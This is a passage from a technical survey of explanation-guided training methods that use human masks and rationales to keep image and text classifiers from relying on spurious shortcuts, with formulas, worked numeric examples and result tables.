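In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut and could mask it exactly. For cases where nobody knows the shortcut, they propose a procedure called find-another-explanation. It first trains a network without a mask. For each training example, it then masks every feature whose gradient is at least a certain fraction (often 0.67) of the largest one, and trains a new network with a penalty on the masked features. Each further round adds the new network's most important features to the mask. The procedure stops when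 accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

On Decoy MNIST, one extra round recovered the accuracy of plain MNIST without human annotation, although some explanations highlighted the squares again by the last round. On the colour images, the second network learned the top-middle rule, and the third, with both rules penalised, did no better than chance. On newsgroup posts, training accuracy stayed high but test accuracy was unstable. The procedure produces several models that are accurate for different reasons, and a person who knows the subject still has to choose among them.

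### A gradient describes only one point

The loss constrains the gradient only at the training examples. In Decoy MNIST, the training squares come in ten shades, 25 grey levels apart. A network's output could be a staircase function of the shade, flat at each of these ten values and rising steeply between them. Its gradient with respect to the shade, and therefore the penalty, would be zero at every training image, even though the network predicts the digit from the shade.

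Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this weakness by penalising the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each example:

$$\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\;\big\|\,m\odot\nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\,\big\|$$

Here $m$ is the mask of the example, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\xi$ is a change of size at most $\epsilon$ that affects only the masked features. On the staircase, a large enough $\epsilon$ reaches the steep parts. If the masked gradient is at most $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, moving the masked features by a distance $\epsilon$ can change the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. A small penalty therefore now limits the model's actual dependence on them.

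Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways: trying random changes and keeping the worst, moving step by step towards a bad point, or computing an upper bound with interval arithmetic. The first two can miss the worst point, while the third always overestimates the maximum. On the worst-scoring group of Decoy MNIST images, accuracy was 85.4% with the original loss and 94.7% with the interval version. The paper gives no interval results for its text dataset or for Salient ImageNet, a collection of natural photographs.

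The formulas for the three approximations do not match the objective. They measure how much the gradient near an example differs from the gradient at the example. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so it would score zero on this measure even if it depended heavily on the shade. To rule out such a model, training would also have to penalise the gradient at the example, as the original loss does.

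### Other explainers in the same loss

The explainer affects what the penalty can express, which networks it suits and how long training takes. Friedrich and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on Decoy MNIST with four versions of the penalty, for 50 passes through the data on the same type of graphics processor:

| Explainer in the penalty | Requirement | Weight of the penalty | Training time |
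|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 96 s |
| Input gradient | Differentiable network | 10 | 492 s |
| Grad-CAM | Convolutional network | 1 | 291 s |
| Contextual decomposition | A rule for every type of layer | 1,000,000 | 451 s |
| Influence function | Differentiable network, repeatedly | 100,000 | 1,009 s |

The weights differ by a factor of a million because the raw penalties differ so much in size. Friedrich and colleagues chose each weight based on the model's accuracy on test images without the shortcut, which a developer may not have.

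**Grad-CAM.** *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) replaces the input gradient with a Grad-CAM map. The loss rescales this map, multiplies it by the mask and squares the result. Because the map is coarse, it suits shortcuts that fill a region, such as a coloured patch, better than those only a few pixels wide. It also takes little compute, since its gradients stop at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. According to Gao and colleagues, the method also gives each class its own weight, for datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others.

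**Contextual decomposition.** *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduces contextual decomposition explanation penalization, or CDEP. The user picks a group of features, such as all the pixels of a patch. The explainer then replaces each value in the network with two numbers, $\beta$ for the part that comes from the group and $\gamma$ for everything else. In the linear example, $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ splits into $\beta = w_2x_2$ for the shade and $\gamma = w_1x_1$ for the strokes. At the output, $\beta$ is the group's importance, and the loss penalises its absolute difference from a target, which is usually zero.

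CDEP scores groups of features, so it can constrain combinations of them. In a version of MNIST where colour identifies the digit, Rieger and colleagues set the importance of every isolated pixel to zero. A single pixel shows a colour but not a shape, so the network had to use pixels in combination.

The split needs only a forward pass, so training requires no gradient of a gradient. Developers can also freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and adjust only the last ones. Rieger and colleagues report that CDEP needs only slightly more memory than normal training, while gradient penalties more than double memory use. Friedrich and colleagues, however, found that CDEP needed the most graphics memory of the six methods they compared. The results may differ partly because the two papers used different networks and Rieger and colleagues froze the early layers in their skin cancer experiment.

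The rules for splitting are another obstacle. A weighted sum splits naturally, but other operations need their own rules. Erion and colleagues point out in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) that this can make CDEP difficult or impossible to use with some architectures, including attention-based networks.

Rieger and colleagues' main test used photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contain a coloured patch. A program made the masks by dividing each image into segments and selecting those whose colour differed strongly from skin. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the images with patches out of the training data raised it to 0.59, achieving most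 of the gain without any explanations.

RRR did worse than no guidance in this test, with an F1 score of 0.46. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients does not help with complex features. However, memory limits had forced them to use small batches and a low learning rate for RRR, and had kept them from searching more widely for good settings. In Friedrich and colleagues' tests on Decoy MNIST, CDEP improved accuracy almost as much with masks over arbitrary regions as with correct ones, so the human knowledge in the masks cannot have been the main cause of that improvement.

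**Influence functions.** An influence function traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the standard formula for the effect of slightly increasing the weight of one training example $z$ on the trained parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the example, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, $H$ would have $10^{12}$ entries.

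In 2021, Shao and colleagues built an RRR-style penalty on this idea and called it "right for better reasons". The penalty is based on how changing a masked pixel in a training image would change the model. According to Friedrich and colleagues, the method replaces $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix, which leaves the derivative of the loss with respect to both pixels and parameters, and multiplies the result by the input gradient. Updating the parameters then requires third derivatives. Training took more than ten times as long as normal, and Friedrich and colleagues had to cap the penalty to keep the gradients from exploding. They consider the method infeasible for larger image datasets.

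It is also unclear how much influence estimates mean in deep networks. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) notes that the estimates are poor at predicting the effect of removing an example and retraining the model. It also shows that an example's influence fades as training continues. These results weaken the interpretation of the quantity that Shao and colleagues penalise as a pixel's effect on the finished model. They do not refute the penalty itself, which never has to predict the result of retraining.

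### Rewarding the right evidence

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduces Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), which trains a model to depend on the image regions that people found useful. Its main application is answering questions about images. Models for this task often learn to answer from the question alone, for instance saying "yellow" whenever someone asks about the colour of bananas.

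The human data come from an experiment in which people saw a question and a blurred image, and sharpened parts of the image until they could answer. The resulting maps cover 40,554 image-question pairs, about 6% of the dataset. The model receives each image as a set of regions proposed by an object detector. HINT gives every region two scores. The human score compares the average human attention inside the region with the average outside it. The model's score is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features, summed over those features.

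The human scores lie between 0 and 1 and the gradients have no fixed scale, so HINT compares only the order of the regions. It finds every pair of regions that the network ranks differently from people and adds up the differences between the network's two scores for each pair. If people score three regions 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and the network scores them 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, only the first two are in the wrong order, and the loss is 0.6. Reducing this loss also requires the gradient of a gradient.

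This loss can be zero while the model still depends on irrelevant regions. If the network's scores for three regions are 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29, the order is right, but the least relevant region counts almost as much as the most relevant one. In a linear model with one relevant region of importance 0.4 and three background regions of 0.3 each, the ranking is also correct, but the background regions together can outweigh the object by 0.9 to 0.4. A reward makes the model use the relevant region more, but it removes a shortcut only if the evidence from that region becomes strong enough to override the shortcut or if the loss also reduces the shortcut's importance.

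Even so, HINT helped in Selvaraju and colleagues' own tests. They used a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test, so guessing from the question fails. HINT raised their base model's accuracy by 7 percentage points, to 46.73%. The best earlier method built on the same network reached 41.17%, so the lead is 5.6 points, although they claim 8 in the paper's introduction. The shortcut was in the wording of the question, and the human maps covered only the image, so nobody could have removed the shortcut by masking part of the image.

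Friedrich and colleagues tested a variant that uses the squared difference between a rescaled Grad-CAM map and a mask of the relevant pixels. It raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST from 78.9% to 96.6%, but on the same design with pictures of clothing it scored 58.2%, no better than an unguided network. They suspect that rewarding the right region was not enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because masks covering only half of the relevant area improved accuracy on these images by 21 points. The squared difference also penalises importance outside the mask, so the variant does more than reward the right region.

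Penalties have the opposite weakness, because a model penalised for using one shortcut can turn to another. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches in the skin lesion images, the explanations showed that the network was using the dark corners of some photographs, which nobody had marked. They recommend combining both kinds of feedback. Gao and colleagues describe a partial step towards this, a loss by Dharma and colleagues that weights the gradients inside and outside the mask separately. Another method, VisFIS, compares explanations with human masks and also trains the model on altered inputs.

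### Coarse and mistaken masks

All of these losses treat the mask as correct, but people draw rough outlines and overlook parts of objects.

One remedy is to choose carefully where to apply the masks. GRADIA, a method built on Grad-CAM, uses what its developers call a reasonability matrix to decide which examples need correction. RES, which the same group published in 2022, changes the loss instead. Gao and colleagues' survey gives it in this form, where $g$ is the model's explanation and $\hat M$ the human mask:

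$$\max\big\{0,\; \|\tilde M - \hat M\| - \lambda\big\} \;+\; \big(g - h_\phi(\hat M)\big)^2$$

In the first term, $\tilde M$ is a two-valued version of the explanation that marks a pixel as important if its value reaches a threshold. The loss ignores disagreement with the human mask up to the margin $\lambda$. The second term compares the original explanation with a smoothed mask. The smoothing function $h_\phi$ consists of small filters like those in a convolutional network, and training adjusts them along with the model. The survey uses the symbol $\lambda$ for both the margin and the threshold, but the example below treats them as separate quantities.

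In this example, an annotator has drawn the outline on a row of six pixels one pixel too far to the right. The threshold is 0.5. A fixed filter, used here instead of the learned one, replaces each mask value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation $g$ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Explanation after the threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
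| Human mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Smoothed mask | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The explanation and the mask disagree on pixels 2 and 5. With a margin of two pixels, the first term is zero. The sum of squared differences is 1.06 for the original mask and 0.56 for the smoothed one, so smoothing cuts the penalty for the annotator's mistake by about half.

This tolerance also applies to real faults. The square in Decoy MNIST covers 16 pixels, so a margin of 16 would not penalise a model that matched the mask perfectly except for also using the entire square. If the annotator has outlined the wrong object, the disagreement exceeds any sensible margin and training pushes the model towards the mistake. When the filters are learned, the second term can fall simply because the smoothed mask moves closer to the explanation, without any improvement in the model.

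The first term is also hard to train with, because a small change in the explanation usually leaves its thresholded version unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The term can therefore affect the model only if training uses an approximation of the threshold.

### Attention and rationales in text

For text, the human annotation is usually a set of highlighted words, called a rationale. Many text models contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the mechanism uses them to compute a weighted average of the words' internal representations, which it passes to the next layer. Supervising attention means comparing these weights with the rationale.

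In "the food was terrible", an annotator might highlight only the last word, which makes the target (0, 0, 0, 1). If the model's attention weights are (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6), the cross-entropy is $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$, and it falls to zero as the last weight approaches 1. Other studies use squared error or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training needs no second derivative because the model already computes its attention weights when it makes a prediction.

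Attention weights may not explain the prediction, however. Suppose a model adds up the contributions of two words, each multiplied by its attention weight. The first word has a weight of 0.9 and a contribution of 0, and the second has a weight of 0.1 and a contribution of 5. The output is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, and all of it comes from the word with the lower weight.

The model also mixes information between words before it applies the attention weights. By then, the representation at the position of "terrible" may contain information about the rest of the sentence, including a shortcut word. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn that attention weights can be useless as faithful explanations.

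Selvaraju and colleagues found a similar problem with images. When they applied their ranking loss to attention weights instead of gradients, the model's attention became more like people's, but the model relied on the wording of the question as much as before. The layers after the attention mechanism could still produce an answer without using the image. The gradient of the answer's score passes through those layers, so a loss on the gradient also constrains them.

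Extracted rationales, a form of the explain-and-predict approach, are a stricter alternative because one component selects words and another predicts the label from those words alone. Developers can train the first component on human rationales. Selecting a word is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, so they either train the two components one after the other or use reinforcement learning to reward selections that lead to correct predictions.

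Extraction can still let a shortcut influence the prediction, because the component that selects words reads the whole text. It could detect a shortcut in one place and encode the label in the words it selects elsewhere. Closer agreement with annotators also doesn't always improve accuracy. Gao and colleagues note that it is not necessarily the best training objective, which has led researchers to try other losses.

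Penalties on irrelevant words also work for text. In one experiment, Rieger and colleagues used a simple rule to find the words that refer to gender and set their target importance to zero, so nobody had to annotate individual sentences.

### Regularisation without a mask

The simplest regulariser for single explanations is the RRR loss with every mask entry set to 1, which penalises large gradients everywhere. Ross and colleagues point out that Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that this can improve generalisation.

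Erion and colleagues' smoothness penalty corresponds to the assumption that the differences in attribution between neighbouring pixels follow a Laplace distribution centred on zero. The negative logarithm of that distribution is proportional to the absolute difference, which gives

$$\Omega = \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} |a_i - a_j|$$

For a row of four attributions, (0, 1, 0, 1) has a penalty of 3 and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a penalty of 0.

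In text, Lei and colleagues use sparsity and continuity penalties to keep extracted rationales short and connected. Suppose 1 marks a selected word and 0 an unselected one. The selections (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) both contain two words, but the first switches between selected and unselected twice and the second three times, so the first has a lower continuity penalty.

Stability concerns how an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Plumb and colleagues combine it with a requirement that a simple explanation should fit the model well. If $l$ is a linear approximation of the model $f$ near an input $x$, and $x'$ is a random nearby input, their regulariser is

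$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}\big[(l(x') - f(x'))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\|g(x) - g(x')\|^2\big]$$

where $g$ is the explanation and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over nearby inputs. The first part is small if the linear approximation predicts the model's output throughout the neighbourhood, and the second if the explanation stays nearly the same. For $f(x) = x^2$ with the gradient as the explanation, moving from 1 to 1.1 changes the explanation from 2 to 2.2 and contributes 0.04 to the second part.

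None of these preferences identifies a shortcut. A heat map that is 1 on the Decoy MNIST square and 0 elsewhere has a smoothness penalty of only 8, because the square sits in the corner and borders just eight other pixels. A vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall in the middle of the image has a penalty of 44. The square is also sparser, with 16 pixels instead of 40. A linear model that depends only on the square's shade has perfectly stable gradients.

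## How can human rationales change the training inputs instead?

Developers can also guide training by using a human mask to edit the training examples, which requires no explanation of the model. The loss then depends only on the model's outputs, so changing the heat map alone cannot lower it.

### Three edits of one image

Take a Decoy MNIST training image of a 7, with a square of shade 80 in one corner, and suppose a person has marked the strokes of the digit as relevant. A developer can make three kinds of example from it:

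- **Keep only the strokes and require the label 7.** A network that relied on the square now has nothing to go on. If it gives the 7 a probability of 0.2, the cross-entropy is 1.61.
- **Remove the strokes and require an uncertain answer.** The square remains, and the target is a probability of 0.1 for every digit. If the network gives the 7 a probability of 0.91 and the other digits 0.01 each, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target is 1.85.
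- **Keep the strokes, randomise the rest and require the label 7.** The copy has a square of random shade. If the shades come from the ten used in training, a network that reads only the square is right on all of the original images, but on only 55% of the training set once every image has one such copy, and on 25% once it has five.

Decoy MNIST is an unusually easy case for the first edit. The digits sit on a black background, so blanking out everything except the digit restores the plain MNIST image. In a photograph, the same edit leaves a cut-out object surrounded by filler.

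### Contrast examples from highlighted text

The second edit has a precedent in text classification. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) used 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One of the three researchers highlighted the phrases that supported the correct label in 1,800 of the reviews, averaging between eight and nine phrases per review. Deleting one highlighted phrase from a review creates a contrast example, for which the classifier should have lower confidence in the correct label than it has for the full review.

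The classifier was a support vector machine, a linear model that tries to separate the two classes by a margin. If $x_i$ is a review, $y_i$ its label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $v_{ij}$ the review without its $j$-th phrase, the extra constraint on the weights $w$ is

$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i - w\cdot v_{ij}) \;\ge\; \mu\,(1-\xi_{ij})$$

The number $\mu$ sets how far the score has to fall, and the slack $\xi_{ij}$ lets training violate the constraint at a cost.

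Suppose a positive review contains the highlighted phrase "the romance was enchanting", and "the" and "was" also occur elsewhere in the review. The model's input records only which words are present, so deleting the phrase removes only "romance" and "enchanting". If their weights are 0.3 and 0.9, the score falls by 1.2 (ignoring the scaling for review length), which is enough for $\mu = 1$.

In a linear model, this fall in the output equals the total attribution of the deleted words, so editing the input and constraining the attribution are equivalent. The two differ in a nonlinear network, where the gradient at the full review may poorly predict the output once the phrase is deleted.

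With 1,600 training reviews, the contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on edited reviews alone. Removing the highlighted phrases lowered accuracy, and keeping only those phrases lowered it even more. The first edit in the list above is therefore a poor replacement for the original data, and later methods add it to the ordinary loss. The second edit is also risky, because the unmarked text evidently contained a good deal of legitimate evidence, and a model required to be completely uncertain about that text would learn to ignore the evidence. The contrast constraint is milder, since it only requires less confidence.

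In a follow-up, *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) dropped the edited examples and modelled how an annotator who knows the right weights would choose phrases to highlight. The highlights then become evidence about those weights.

### Counterexamples

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) bases its interactive method, CAIPI, on the third edit. CAIPI picks an unlabelled example and shows a user the model's prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label. If it is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user points out the irrelevant components, such as words or groups of pixels. For each of these, CAIPI adds $c$ copies of the example to the training data, with the same label but a different value for that component.

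The new value can be random, a chosen alternative, or one taken from another training example of the same class. The last option fails if the component is a perfect shortcut. On Decoy MNIST, for example, the square from another image of a 7 would have the same shade.

Teso and Kersting explain why the copies work with a linear classifier. Suppose two copies differ only in the shade of the square, $x_2$, and both lie exactly on the margin. They have the same score, so $w_2$ times the difference in shade must be zero, which means $w_2$ is zero. Copies beyond the margin can have different scores, so in practice the counterexamples only push the weight towards zero.

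They tested the copies on pictures of clothing with Decoy MNIST's grey squares, using a small neural network:

| Training data or loss | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 counterexample per image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 counterexamples per image | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 counterexamples per image | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

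One copy per image brought most of the gain. Five copies did about as well as the gradient penalty but made the training set six times as large. The program had the position of every square and randomised its pixels, so no users took part in this test.

Counterexamples helped less when the model could satisfy them without giving up the unwanted rule. Either of two rules classifies Ross and colleagues' 5 × 5 colour images equally well. On these images, counterexamples had little effect on a support vector machine that spreads its weights over many features, and it kept using both rules. A version trained to use few non-zero weights moved clearly towards whichever rule the counterexamples supported.

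For newsgroup posts, Teso and Kersting adapted Zaidan and colleagues' contrast examples to words that the explanation had wrongly highlighted, and the model's explanations improved. *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Slany, 2025) generalises CAIPI.

### The four VisFIS objectives

Developers can edit inputs and constrain attributions together. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combines two objectives of each kind for answering questions about images. As in HINT, the features are image regions proposed by an object detector. A human mask $e$ is 1 for regions that matter for the question and 0 for the others, and $u = 1 - e$ marks the irrelevant regions. The input $x_e$ shows only the relevant regions and $x_u$ only the irrelevant ones, with a fixed filler replacing whatever is hidden. The attribution $a$ is the input gradient summed over each region, and $a_u$ is the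 part of $a$ that falls on irrelevant regions.

| Objective | Loss | What it acts on | Accuracy when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $\text{CE}\big(f(x_e),\, y\big)$ | Input | 40.9% |
| Uncertainty | $\text{KL}\big(\text{uniform},\, f(x_u)\big)$ | Input | 38.3% |
| Invariance | $\lVert a_u \rVert_1$ | Attribution | 38.9% |
| Alignment | $1 - \cos(a, e)$ | Attribution | 41.6% |

CE is the cross-entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Sufficiency and uncertainty are the first two of the 7 edits. Invariance rescales the whole attribution to unit length, then adds up the absolute attributions of the irrelevant regions. Alignment uses the cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two lists of scores and ignores their scale. The paper omits the "1 −" from this term, but minimising the similarity itself would push the explanation away from the mask. The table shows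 the form given by Dembinsky and colleagues.

To make the model uncertain, an earlier method by Chang and colleagues required it to predict any class except the correct one. A model could meet that requirement by confidently predicting a wrong class. The uniform target prevents this because it assigns equal probability to every class.

The table shows accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks, for test questions whose mix of types differs from training. An unguided model scored 36.8%, and a model trained with all four objectives scored 43.8%. When the test questions had the same mix as in training, the gain was much smaller, from 71.4% to 72.8%. On two datasets of natural photographs, the gains under the changed mix were 3.1 and 2.5 points. A stronger pretrained model improved only from 73.8% to 74.8% on CLEVR-XAI.

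Part of the benefit of sufficiency does not come from human knowledge. Training the model to answer correctly with random regions hidden raised accuracy to 39.1%, more than half of the gain from sufficiency with human masks. The full method does depend on human masks, since its accuracy fell to 33.3% with random ones.

Ying and colleagues also tried an invariance objective that edits inputs, similar to the third edit. It penalises the difference between the model's output for the relevant regions alone and its output after some irrelevant regions reappear. Used alone, this objective scored 35.9%, below the unguided model, so the final method uses the attribution version. Alignment was the best single objective in their study, although Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) found sufficiency more effective against planted shortcuts.

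### Perturbations or gradient penalties?

Because a gradient penalty constrains the model only at the training points, *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* argues that developers should instead train the model to give the right answer while the irrelevant features change. Its mask $m$ marks irrelevant features, and its objective is

$$\sum_{n}\Big\{\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\xi\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + m_n\odot \xi),\, y_n\big)\Big\}$$

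The second term is the loss for the worst change $\xi$ that moves no irrelevant feature by more than $\kappa$. Ghitu and colleagues search the same kind of neighbourhood for the worst gradient instead.

The earlier two-label model, with a stroke weight of 1 and a shade weight of 2, has an ordinary loss of 0.049 on an example of the first label with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. With $\kappa = 1$, the worst shade is 0, the probability of the correct label falls to 0.731 and the loss rises to 0.313. With $\kappa = 2$, the worst shade is −1, the model gets the label wrong and the loss is 1.313. A model with weights of 3 and 0 has a loss of 0.049 in every case. Predicting 0.5 for everything avoids the gradient penalty but doesn't help here, because the loss is then 0.693 in both terms.

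The paper's theoretical argument uses Gaussian processes, models that define a probability distribution over functions. One number $s$ controls how quickly these functions tend to vary, and one of the two input features is irrelevant. Even if the fitted function has zero slope along the irrelevant feature at every training point, moving that feature by $\delta$ changes the output by at least an amount proportional to $s\delta$. Reducing this change requires a smaller $s$, which also makes the function vary more slowly along the relevant feature.

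With perturbation training, the change is at most

$$2\,C\,s\,\delta_{\max}\,f_{\max}$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible change in the irrelevant feature and $f_{\max}$ the largest output. The number $C$ is the greatest distance, measured along the irrelevant feature, between any possible input and the nearest one that the model fits well. Covering more of the possible perturbations lowers $C$, so the bound can shrink without further smoothing. But nothing guarantees a small $C$, and the theorems do not cover neural networks. The paper adds a two-dimensional test with a small network. The gradient penalty produced a boundary that was vertical, as it should be, at the training points but curved between them. Strong smoothing straightened it, while perturbation training needed none.

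Perturbing irrelevant features works less well when there are many of them. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features all equal the label, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training a linear model with random noise on the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of $K/(K+D)$. For $K = 10$, that weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature but 0.09 with a hundred. Because the noise differs from feature to feature, it averages out over a hundred of them, and their mean is still close to the label. Counterexamples avoid this problem by replacing the irrelevant features with values unrelated to the label, so averaging them does not recover it.

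The experiments approximate the worst change with random noise, step-by-step search or interval bounds, as Ghitu and colleagues do, except that the random-noise loss is an average rather than the worst case. The table gives accuracy on the worst-scoring group of test images.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
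| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Step-by-step search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bound | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bound and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

On leaves and lesions, the two stronger approximations beat the gradient penalty by 4 to 10 points. On this version of Decoy MNIST, where the irrelevant patch fills half of the image, only the combinations worked well. The gradients showed that the penalty had made the model less sensitive to both the digit and the patch, while interval training had kept it sensitive to the digit but also left some sensitivity to the patch, which may explain this result.

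In the lesion test, the guided models did better than the unguided network on benign lesions without a coloured patch, but all of them missed more cancers. The worst-group figure does not show this trade-off. The unguided network recognised 79.6% of cancerous lesions, compared with 71.7% for the step-by-step search and 63.2% for the gradient penalty. The leaf test also favours these methods, because its images have a uniform colour in place of the background, which helps any model that ignores the background.

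Cost limits the choice too. The step-by-step search is expensive, and the paper recommends interval bounds only for networks with fewer than four layers.

### When an edit leaves a trace

Hiding part of an input means replacing it with something else, and the model can react to the replacement. Zaidan and colleagues noticed this problem in 2007. An annotator might mark the crossing in the middle of an 8 as what distinguishes it from a 0, but turning those pixels white or black creates new shapes that the classifier may respond to.

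In VisFIS, accuracy depended heavily on what filled the hidden regions. When Ying and colleagues trained with sufficiency and alignment together, validation accuracy was 70.7% with a filler value of −1 and 68.6% with zeros. It fell to 46.1% when they shuffled the hidden values among themselves, even though shuffling keeps the numbers realistic.

A model can also learn to adjust its confidence in response to the filler itself. After training with the uncertainty objective alone, the VisFIS model answered only 10.8% of questions correctly when given only the relevant regions, compared with 48.8% for the unguided model. It had probably learned to be uncertain whenever regions were missing. Training with the sufficiency objective alone had the opposite effect, raising the model's average confidence from 55% to 81% on inputs that showed only irrelevant regions. With all four objectives, accuracy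 on the relevant regions was 76.7% and confidence on the irrelevant ones was 44%, so the two edits partly correct each other.

If a developer paints over an object, such as a boot, in its exact shape, the outline still shows what was there, and the uncertainty objective then penalises the model for recognising a shape it should use. Dembinsky and colleagues avoid this by covering the object with a circle large enough to enclose its bounding box. The circle also hides some of the background, and its size still roughly indicates the object's size.

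Some shortcuts can't be removed by deleting part of the image. If every picture of a boot has a blue tint, the boot is still blue after its background is removed, and the model can still use the colour. Giving each copy a random tint would break the link between the colour and the label, but the developer would need to know that the tint is the problem, which a mask of the boot doesn't show, and have a program that can change it.

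## How is a prior about the whole model enforced?

A developer can enforce a belief about the whole model during training in several ways. They can penalise attributions averaged over many examples, compare every example's attributions with the same target, or work through a simpler model that imitates the network.

### Penalising average attributions

For each training batch, the program computes an attribution for every example, takes absolute values so that positive and negative ones cannot cancel, and averages them feature by feature. If $\phi_i^{\ell}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ in example $\ell$, the importance of the feature over $n$ examples is

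$$\bar\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \lvert \phi_i^{\ell} \rvert$$

The penalty is then some function of this list of importances.

Erion and colleagues, in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, combine this average with an explainer of their own, expected gradients. It adapts integrated gradients, whose results depend on the choice of baseline. With a black image as the baseline, for example, a black pixel never gets any credit, because it does not differ from the baseline. Expected gradients use other examples from the dataset instead:

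$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x'$ is a randomly chosen training example and $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the model is $f = 2x_1$, where $x_1$ is 0 in half of the examples and 1 in the other half. For an example with $x_1 = 1$, half of the choices of $x'$ give $(1-1)\times 2 = 0$ and half give $(1-0)\times 2 = 2$, so the attribution is the average, 1. This equals the output for this example (2) minus the average output (1). For an example with $x_1 = 0$, the attribution is −1.

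These two attributions average to zero, as they would in any model. Swapping the example and the reference reverses the sign of $x_i - x'_i$ but doesn't change the path between them or the gradients along it. If both come from the same dataset, each feature's signed attributions therefore average exactly zero. A penalty on the signed average of expected gradients would have no effect, so the absolute values are essential.

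Integrated gradients need many passes through the network for each explanation, but Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients can work in training with one random reference and one value of $t$ per example, because the errors average out over many steps. This adds one gradient calculation to each training step. The errors average out less well when the penalty uses absolute values. For example, estimates of +1 and −1 average to a true attribution of 0, but their absolute values average to 1. Erion and colleagues used one reference for images, where the penalty applied to each example separately. They used ten for the gene data described below and all 100 training examples for the medical records.

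In tests on synthetic data with correlated features, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures of how well an explainer finds important features, though mostly by small margins. Rieger and colleagues left expected gradients out of their skin lesion test because they considered them too slow and memory-intensive. But when the test was rerun while training the whole network, expected gradients were faster and used less memory than CDEP. Erion and colleagues, who ran this second test, accept that CDEP is probably more efficient when most of the network is frozen and only a few groups of features need a score.

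### Priors on gene graphs

Biologists often know which genes interact without knowing which of them matter for a given prediction. Erion and colleagues turn this knowledge into a penalty on differences in importance between linked genes:

$$\Omega_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2$$

$W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between genes $i$ and $j$, or 0 if there is no link. Suppose three genes form a chain, with a link of strength 1 between the first and second and another between the second and third. If their average attributions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the penalty is $0.1^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17$. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the penalty is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. The total importance is 1.2 in both cases, so the penalties differ only because the network distributes importance differently among the genes.

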